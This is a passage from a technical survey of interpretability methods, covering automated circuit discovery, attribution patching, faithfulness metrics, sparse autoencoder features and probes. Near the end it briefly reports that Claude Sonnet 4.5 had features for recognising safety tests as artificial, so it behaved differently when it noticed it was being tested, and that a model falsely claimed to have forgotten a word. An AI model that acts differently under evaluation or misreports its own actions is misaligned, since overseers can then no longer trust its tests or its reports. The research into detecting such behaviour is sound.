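GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges between its heads and MLP layers. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of them, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Every head in the circuit that Conmy and colleagues show for indirect objects also belongs to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. But ACDC was very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and failed in some settings.

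### Estimating every patch from one gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge. The cost grows quickly, since, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, patching $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. Let $L$ be the measure of success, such as the logit difference, and let $e$ be the activation that flows along an edge. Then

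$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) \approx L(e_{\text{clean}}) + (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^T \left. \frac{\partial L}{\partial e} \right|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient $\partial L / \partial e$ is the rate at which $L$ changes when $e$ changes slightly. Running the model once on each prompt gives the activations. A single backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by the estimated change in $L$ and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

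The formula assumes that $L$ changes at a constant rate from the clean activation to the corrupted one. Suppose $L = \mathrm{ReLU}(e)$, where $e$ has a clean value of 1 and a corrupted value of −3. The gradient at 1 is 1, so the formula predicts a change of −4, but $L$ only falls from 1 to 0. If the clean value of $e$ is −1 and the corrupted value is 2, the gradient is 0 and the formula predicts no change, although $L$ rises by 2.

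It fails completely when $L$ is the KL divergence that ACDC uses. The model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient at that point is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference.

Even so, their estimates were rough. When they compared estimated effects with real patches on a small model that completes Python documentation, the $R^2$ was only 0.27, and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. Yet EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, perhaps partly because ranking edges requires less accuracy than measuring their effects. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, so a method can score lower for finding something real that people missed. They recommend running EAP first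 and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients from several points between the clean and corrupted inputs (IG stands for integrated gradients). In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first quarter of the way from 1 to −3 and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 0.25, so the estimate is $-4 \times 0.25 = -1$, which is correct.

### How the methods compare

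*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. The best methods for locating circuits were attribution and mask optimisation, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. The competition scored circuits by the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so it did not use hand-made circuits as the answer key. Combining several methods worked well, as did discarding components whose contributions were unstable.

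The newer *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports much worse results for EAP-IG. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the original accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. These results don't directly contradict the benchmark, because a method can do badly at the small sizes ACDC chooses and still do well over a range of sizes. ACDC has an advantage when very few edges remain because it tests each deletion with all the previous ones in place, while attribution scores each edge as if the rest of the model were intact. I think performance at small sizes matters more for a circuit meant for a person to read.

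The indirect-object circuit is becoming less useful for testing how well language models can search for circuits, because they may have learned the answer in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups and gives head numbers. The response wrongly credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI agent that reports the right heads may have found them by experiment or reproduced them from its training data.

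### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure comes from one way of removing the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the removal procedure. Wang and colleagues had described specific edges between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so the circuit probably lacks something that normally weakens that preference. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Using activations from individual corrupted sentences as replacements, instead of averages, also lowered them, though for edges this difference was not statistically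 significant.

The score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives $2 / 2.25 = 89\%$. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second procedure also gave much higher scores on the real data. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

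Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation is correct because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the edge looks irrelevant. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information and breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with activations from other inputs, so their methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the ablation used in the search, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

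In the Mary and John example, too, averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. With zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include the components that determine that a name is needed.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned criteria much like those of Wang and colleagues into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Circuits that people had built into a model by hand passed the tests, while circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

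### Patching only part of an activation

A head's output can carry several signals at once, as the outputs of the S-inhibition heads do. To isolate one signal, researchers can patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction or in a subspace spanned by several. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this can give convincing but misleading results.

An invented activation with two coordinates, $(u, v)$, shows the problem. The value of $u$ is 1 when "Mary" comes before "John" and −1 when she comes after, but no later layer reads it. Later layers add $3v$ to the logit difference, but $v$ is 0 on every normal sentence. Take an original activation of $(1, 0)$ and another sentence's activation of $(-1, 0)$. Replacing the whole activation has no effect, because $v$ stays at 0. Now patch only along the direction $(1, 1)$. The original has a component of $(0.5, 0.5)$ along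 it and the other sentence has $(-0.5, -0.5)$, so the result is

$$(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5) + (-0.5, -0.5) = (0, -1)$$

The logit difference falls by 3 because the patch has combined a signal that the rest of the model doesn't use with a pathway that is normally dormant. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the model stores the order of the names along $(1, 1)$ and uses it to choose the answer. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in the indirect-object task itself.

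Wu and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also rule out explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the examples from real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Both sides accept that the arithmetic is possible, but they disagree about how often it misleads and how to recognise it. One warning sign is that patching part of an activation has a much larger effect than patching all of it. But this can also happen without an illusion, for instance when an activation carries two real signals that cancel each other out.

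The question matters because a leading method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses training to find a subspace whose patches have the desired effect. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was the best method for locating variables inside a model. Organisers of the 2025 competition scored entries for locating variables by whether an intervention changed the model's behaviour as expected. A subspace that works through a dormant pathway could pass that test.

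### Several circuits for one behaviour

When components are redundant, as the name movers are, a behaviour may have more than one circuit. Suppose that heads $a$ and $b$ both output 1 when "Mary" is the answer, and that a later layer adds them but caps the sum at 1. A circuit with only one of the heads, whichever it is, reproduces the output. ACDC would delete whichever head's connection it tried first, because the other head suffices, and then keep the other connection. Conmy and colleagues found a case where the order of the search changed the result. The completeness test can detect that a circuit with only $a$ is missing $b$, because removing $a$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty while the model still outputs 1 through $b$.

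Méloux and colleagues studied the problem in 2025 in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could support several interpretations. (What this means for mechanistic explanation in general is a separate debate.)

The model could solve the indirect-object task by at least two natural rules. It might choose the name that is not the subject of the last clause, or the name that occurs only once. Both rules give "Mary" in all 15 templates. The circuit suggests that the model relies on repetition, so Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her anything. Mary is still not the subject of the last clause, but her name now occurs twice. The model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was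 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result still partly supports the duplicate-detection account, but the model kept choosing "Mary" in most cases, so something other than the number of mentions must have helped it.

### Certified circuits

The choice of prompts can also change the result. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites another study by Méloux and colleagues, in which paraphrasing the prompts was enough to make EAP-IG return markedly different circuits. The method in *Certified Circuits* adds a guarantee of stability to any existing search algorithm. It randomly deletes some of the prompts, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times (1,000 in the paper's experiments). The method includes a component in the certified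 circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and rules it out if the algorithm omits it that often. Otherwise the method abstains, which also keeps the component out of the circuit.

If each prompt has a probability $p$ of deletion, these decisions stay the same for any dataset within $r$ changes of the original, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one prompt and

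$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the setting Anani and colleagues use for image models, the ratio is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would extend it to 59 changes, but the algorithm would then need a large dataset to have enough examples left. The method estimates the shares from random samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

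On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, and the certified version needed 12.9%. If the graph has about as many edges as the one Conmy and colleagues used, 12.9% is still more than 4,000 edges, too many to explain one by one as Wang and colleagues explained attention heads. On a harder version of the task, with prompts that differed from those used in the search, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit and 79% for the full model. Anani and colleagues take the circuit's surprising advantage over the full model as a sign that the method removes harmful components. But it also means that the circuit does not reproduce the model's mistakes, whereas a faithful explanation should reproduce them.

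*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit stays faithful across a continuous range of inputs or replacement values. This addresses the complaint that ablation tests only a few samples. According to Anani and colleagues, the proofs currently work only for small models and simple image datasets.

A certified circuit is stable but not necessarily correct. If the search algorithm makes the same mistake on every subset of the prompts, the method will certify the mistake. The method can also fail when heads are redundant. Suppose the algorithm selects one of two interchangeable heads in half of the runs and the other head in the other half. Neither comes close to the threshold, so the certified circuit leaves out both, even if the model cannot do the task without at least one of them.

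## Dictionary features in language models

The nodes are neurons in the curve circuit and attention heads in the indirect-object circuit. Both can be hard to interpret in language models, because one neuron may respond to several things and one head may carry several signals. If superposition is the reason, the separate features still exist as overlapping directions in a layer, and it should be possible to find them. Sparse autoencoders are used to find such directions, and in 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues separately reported success with them on language models. Researchers then increasingly used "feature" to mean an entry in the dictionary that the autoencoder learns, with each entry made up of a direction and a rule for how active it is on a given input.

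### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two layers. The encoder reads an activation vector $x$ from the model and computes one number, $f_i(x)$, for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by that number and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

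Here $w_i$ holds the encoder's weights for entry $i$, while $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the activation of each active entry, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by combining tiny activations with very long directions.

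The penalty matters because the dictionary usually has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions, so the same vector has many exact decompositions. Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with $c = 0$. Then

$$(1.2,\ 1.6) = 1.2\, d_1 + 1.6\, d_2 = 2\, d_3$$

Both decompositions are perfect, but the first costs $2.8\lambda$ and the second $2\lambda$, so training favours the one with a single active entry. An encoder that finds it is

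$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{3}{4} x_2), \quad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac{4}{3} x_1), \quad f_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2.5 x_1 + 2.5 x_2 - 5)$$

On $(1.2, 1.6)$ the autoencoder's three features have activations 0, 0 and 2. On $(2, 0)$ only $f_1$ is active, and on $(0, 2)$ only $f_2$, so the autoencoder can distinguish three features in a layer with two neurons. It is worse at detecting weak signals. On $(0.6, 0.8)$, the third feature at half strength, all three activations are zero and the autoencoder reconstructs nothing.

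The penalty also pushes nonzero activations below their true values. With $\lambda = 0.2$, lowering $f_3$ from 2 to 1.9 adds 0.01 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.02, so the total loss falls. Many later autoencoders, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input.

Dictionary training uses only the activations of one layer, not what the model does with them afterwards. A feature's effect on the model's output is therefore an independent test of whether the feature has been interpreted correctly.

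### The Arabic-script feature

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Features in such a small model affect the logits almost directly, so their effects are easy to calculate. The team trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 entries.

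One of these entries responds to Arabic script. The team selected it partly because a program can easily check for the script using character codes. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5, so only strong activations are very specific to Arabic script.

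The feature's sensitivity, the share of Arabic text on which it fires, is less impressive. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", in any of the five cases the team noticed. Another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Across 40 million tokens, the first feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with the program's classification of the text.

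As expected, the feature also raises the logits of Arabic characters, and setting it to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron is equivalent to the feature. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random seed, with its own dictionary, they found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

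To find out whether typical features are as clear as this one, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when only their strongest examples are considered. On a scale where a score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. The exact numbers are weak evidence because they come from a single rater on the team, but the gap is very large, and features also did better in an automated test. Claude used written explanations to predict which tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely, and it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance would give 50%.

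Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP layer's contribution the dictionary captures. They replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which raised the model's loss 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did. The dictionary therefore recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. These figures include the contribution of entries that nobody can interpret.

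### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. Dead features, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, leaving about 12 million in the largest that fired.

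The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The feature does more than recognise the words "Golden Gate Bridge", since it also fires on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Chinese, Greek and Russian. It fires on photographs of the bridge too, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text.

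Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature, holding its activation at a chosen value while the model ran. If the feature's normal activation is $f_i(x)$ and the chosen value is $v$, this adds $(v - f_i(x))\, d_i$ to the residual stream. When they clamped the feature at ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presented the effect to the public with a version of the model that kept bringing up the bridge. The demonstration shows that the direction can cause the model to talk about the bridge, but not how the model uses the feature at ordinary strengths, because the clamped activation is far above any that occurs naturally.

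A feature for errors in computer code gives more detailed evidence. It fires when the variable `right` is misspelled as `rihgt` in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs. Clamping the feature high makes the model report an error in a correct program. Clamping it to a large negative value makes the model predict the output a faulty program would have produced without the bug. The feature thus seems to represent the presence of an error.

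Later experiments suggest that steering with features is hard to control. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to get a similar effect from an open model. The best steering strength was about half the typical size of the layer's activations, and the usable range around it was narrow. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) went beyond qualitative demonstrations and measured social bias. It found that a feature could also shift biases unrelated to its label.

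Sensitivity was also harder to measure than for Arabic script, because no program can recognise every text about neuroscience. In July 2024, Anthropic had Claude rate how relevant four concepts were to 160,000 snippets of text, then checked whether the matching features fired on the relevant ones. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The other features did not match their labels perfectly, and there was some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic. A feature labelled "brain sciences" may therefore not fire on some text about that topic, so the label is more reliable when the feature fires than when it doesn't.

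### Joining features into circuits

A list of features does not explain how a model computes anything. As a first step, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and set each active feature to zero in turn. A feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness contributed most to the answer "sad" rather than "happy". But both features are in the same layer, so the experiment does not show how one leads to the other.

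Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, connected features across layers. They worked with Pythia-70M, a small open model, and trained separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. No autoencoder copies its input perfectly, so they wrote each activation vector as

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$$

and kept the error $\varepsilon(x)$ as a node of its own. With the error included, the features and errors together reproduce the model exactly. The rest of the procedure resembles EAP-IG, except that it scores nodes as well as edges.

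In one test, the model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the nodes, because some of them are error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can contain anything the dictionary missed. Performance dropped severely when they removed the residual stream's error nodes.

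The circuit drawn and annotated for this task has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause between the subject and the verb, and others promote matching verb forms. This is a plausible outline of the algorithm, but about four-fifths of the performance depends on parts that the diagram omits.

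Their most practical experiment removed an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on a training set in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. The circuit behind its answers contained 67 features. The researchers inspected the text that activates each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, for example because they promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

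| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Half the people in the test were men, so an accuracy of 50% on gender means the classifier's output gives no information about gender. Removing the features brought accuracy on gender close to 50%, and after retraining on the original biased data, the classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose which ones to remove.

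The result is impressive because the method needed no examples of female professors or male nurses. But gender is easy to recognise from a list of words. The researchers would have found it harder to judge features that reflected, say, the website each biography came from.

### Features split, and general features develop holes

The contents of a dictionary depend on its size. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 entries has a single feature for Base64 strings, while the one with 4,096 has three. One of the three fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token, because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a single digit cannot be a digit. The third feature fires on strings that decode to ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest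 dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

This is a problem if features are meant to be the network's basic units, because a basic unit cannot also be eleven features. As an explanation, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has a fixed set of true features, grouped in clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary has room for only one entry per cluster. A small dictionary would then summarize a large one, and the choice of size would matter little. But they also observed that features sometimes merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the dictionaries do not form a simple hierarchy.

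Absorption is a more harmful version of the same problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described it in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letter of a word. A feature may fire on almost all words that start with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" encodes its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty rewards combining a general feature with a more specific one. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction $s$ and the remaining meaning of "short" as a direction $m$, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the model's activation is $s + m$. A dictionary with separate entries for $s$ and $m$ needs two feature activations of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with the combined direction $(s + m)/\sqrt{2}$ needs one feature activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries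 reconstruct the model's activation exactly, so training favours the combined entry, and the general feature for S does not activate on "short".

Specificity tests cannot detect these gaps, since the S feature is right every time it fires. The Arabic feature seems to follow the same pattern, as it does not fire on "al-", where a second Arabic feature fires instead. The risk is greatest when someone uses a feature as an alarm, because the cases it misses are likely to be common special cases with their own dictionary entries. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to remove it. A later design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones so that the general entries must work without the specific ones. This reduces absorption but makes the copy somewhat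 less accurate.

### No final dictionary

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture implies that larger and larger dictionaries should approach the true set of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mainly on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They moved entries from a large dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether this improved the reconstruction of the model's activations. Some entries improved it when added, so they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others helped only when they replaced existing entries. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones partly split the same information into finer pieces.

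Leask and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the directions of another dictionary instead of on the model's activations. Many of those directions split into meaningful parts, which would not be expected if they were basic units. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that no dictionary size is the correct one and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. The Einstein entry is still accurate as one possible level of description, just as "physicist" and "German-born physicist" are both accurate descriptions of him.

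Even at a fixed size, the learned features depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. With 131,000 dictionary entries for one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders with the ReLU and penalty described above learned more consistent features across seeds than TopK autoencoders did.

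This seems to contradict the earlier finding that features recur even in a different transformer, where the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But that dictionary was much smaller and used the more stable design. Bricken and colleagues also let several features share a best match, which makes good matches easier to find. Common, distinctive features such as the one for Arabic script probably recur, while whether the many finer ones do depends more on chance. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

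### Random networks get similar scores

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good measure of learned features should give it a low score. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The dictionary contained many features that fire on a single token, such as "nature" or a full stop, and others they could not interpret.

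Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the trained models, the same models before training, and versions in which they had replaced the weights, either including or excluding the embeddings, with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, drawing a new one each time a token occurred.

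For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and predicted from each explanation whether the feature fires on those tokens. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the control scored close to that. The trained and random models both scored far higher, and among the larger models their scores were often hard to tell apart. Other standard measures, such as how much of the variance the autoencoder's reconstruction explains, were also similar in many settings.

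An autoencoder can find interpretable features even in a random network because the network still gives every occurrence of a word such as "nature" the same embedding, and later layers preserve much of that regularity. The autoencoder can then find a feature for the word, and "fires on the word 'nature'" is an excellent explanation of it. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

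The experiment gives more reason to doubt the average score than the features themselves. A high average is often the main evidence that an autoencoder has worked, but a dictionary whose features mostly respond to individual words can also get one. The experiment doesn't cast doubt on features that have passed a test of their effects, because a random network makes useless predictions and has no behaviour for a feature to explain. It also can't explain a feature that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Heap and colleagues accept that some features clearly reflect learned computation. They recommend that researchers routinely include a random network for comparison and measure how abstract the features are.

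### Simple probes often do better

People often want to detect one known property, such as whether a request is harmful. They can look for a suitable dictionary feature or train a probe on labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods in a few cases. For each probe, they subtracted the activations on one or more negative examples from those on positive examples and used the difference as a direction. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where a dictionary feature succeeded. However, they used only a handful of examples, which is very few for a probe, and did not claim that the result would hold with more.

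Larger comparisons have favoured probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification datasets and created conditions in which dictionary features ought to help, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. Classifiers built on dictionary features won on some datasets, but adding them to the methods the researchers could choose from for each dataset brought no consistent gain. Dictionary features also looked promising for finding misleading cues in data, the kind of problem Marks and colleagues had worked on, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

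Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tested probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests in a style absent from the probes' training data. Ordinary linear probes did very well. Probes limited to a few dictionary features did worse, especially on requests in the unfamiliar style. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept using them as one of their tools.

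A probe has an inherent advantage in these comparisons. It uses the whole activation vector and is trained on labels to find the direction that matters for the task, while the autoencoder is trained without those labels and discards part of the vector. But this advantage would not exist if the dictionary contained a clean feature for every property the model represents, so these results count against the more ambitious claims for dictionaries as well as against their practical use.

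### The part that stays unreconstructed

The Sonnet dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. For Marks and colleagues' much smaller model, the error was 1–15%. This remainder can't be ignored, because removing it from the feature circuits seriously degraded their performance.

Part of what dictionaries miss probably consists of rare features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They also found, across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, that a concept has roughly an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency in the training data is about one divided by the number of working entries in the dictionary. With 12 million working entries, that is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs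 once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working entries for the same chance.

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah compared these missing features to dark matter. Claude has information about individual coffee shops in San Francisco, but the dictionary has features for only some of the city's neighbourhoods, so he estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found. He thought most of a model's features might be too rare for any current method to resolve.

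A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept can still capture that concept in its reconstruction by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Missing rare features also may not explain all of the reconstruction error. If the model uses features with more than one dimension, a dictionary of single directions will fit them badly, and a larger dictionary would only approximate them with more and more directions.

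### What defenders claim, and how people use dictionaries now

The strongest remaining argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a property, so somebody must already suspect that the property matters. Templeton and colleagues give an example from a conversation in which a user asked Sonnet to forget a word. The model claimed to have done so, although it cannot delete text from its own context. Among the features active just before the reply was one for internal conflict. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget it. They would not have thought of training a probe for internal conflict. (A feature for honesty, which is a much more obvious candidate, worked as well.)

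The other argument concerns compute. Training a dictionary takes a lot of it, but one dictionary supplies millions of candidate directions, and a few prompts are often enough to find the relevant ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) sum up a common compromise in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. On this view, dictionaries do lose to probes at acting on known concepts, but they should be used to discover unknown ones.

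Anthropic has used dictionaries in this exploratory way in safety tests of new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the company's researchers looked for features that had become more active on the test scenarios during training. Some of these represented fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model recognised the scenarios as artificial. Suppressing such features made the model behave worse in some of the tests. Because the researchers checked this effect directly, the result is useful even if the dictionary is incomplete and another seed would have divided the features differently.

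Sparse autoencoders remain a standard tool in 2026. Barez and colleagues present them as a main method of extracting features, and list dead and duplicate features, absorption, splitting and instability across seeds as known failures. They also cover several related methods, including transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. This makes it easier to trace circuits from one layer to the next.

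## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that traced circuits of dictionary features through Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to prompts ranging from geography to poetry. The method produces an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph's nodes are mostly the features active on that prompt, and its edges estimate how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others and the output. Marks and colleagues had already connected features in a much smaller model, but they used sparse autoencoders, which are awkward for tracing circuits.

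### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model. Tracing a circuit requires knowing how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, but thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between the two. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates some later feature on one input, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

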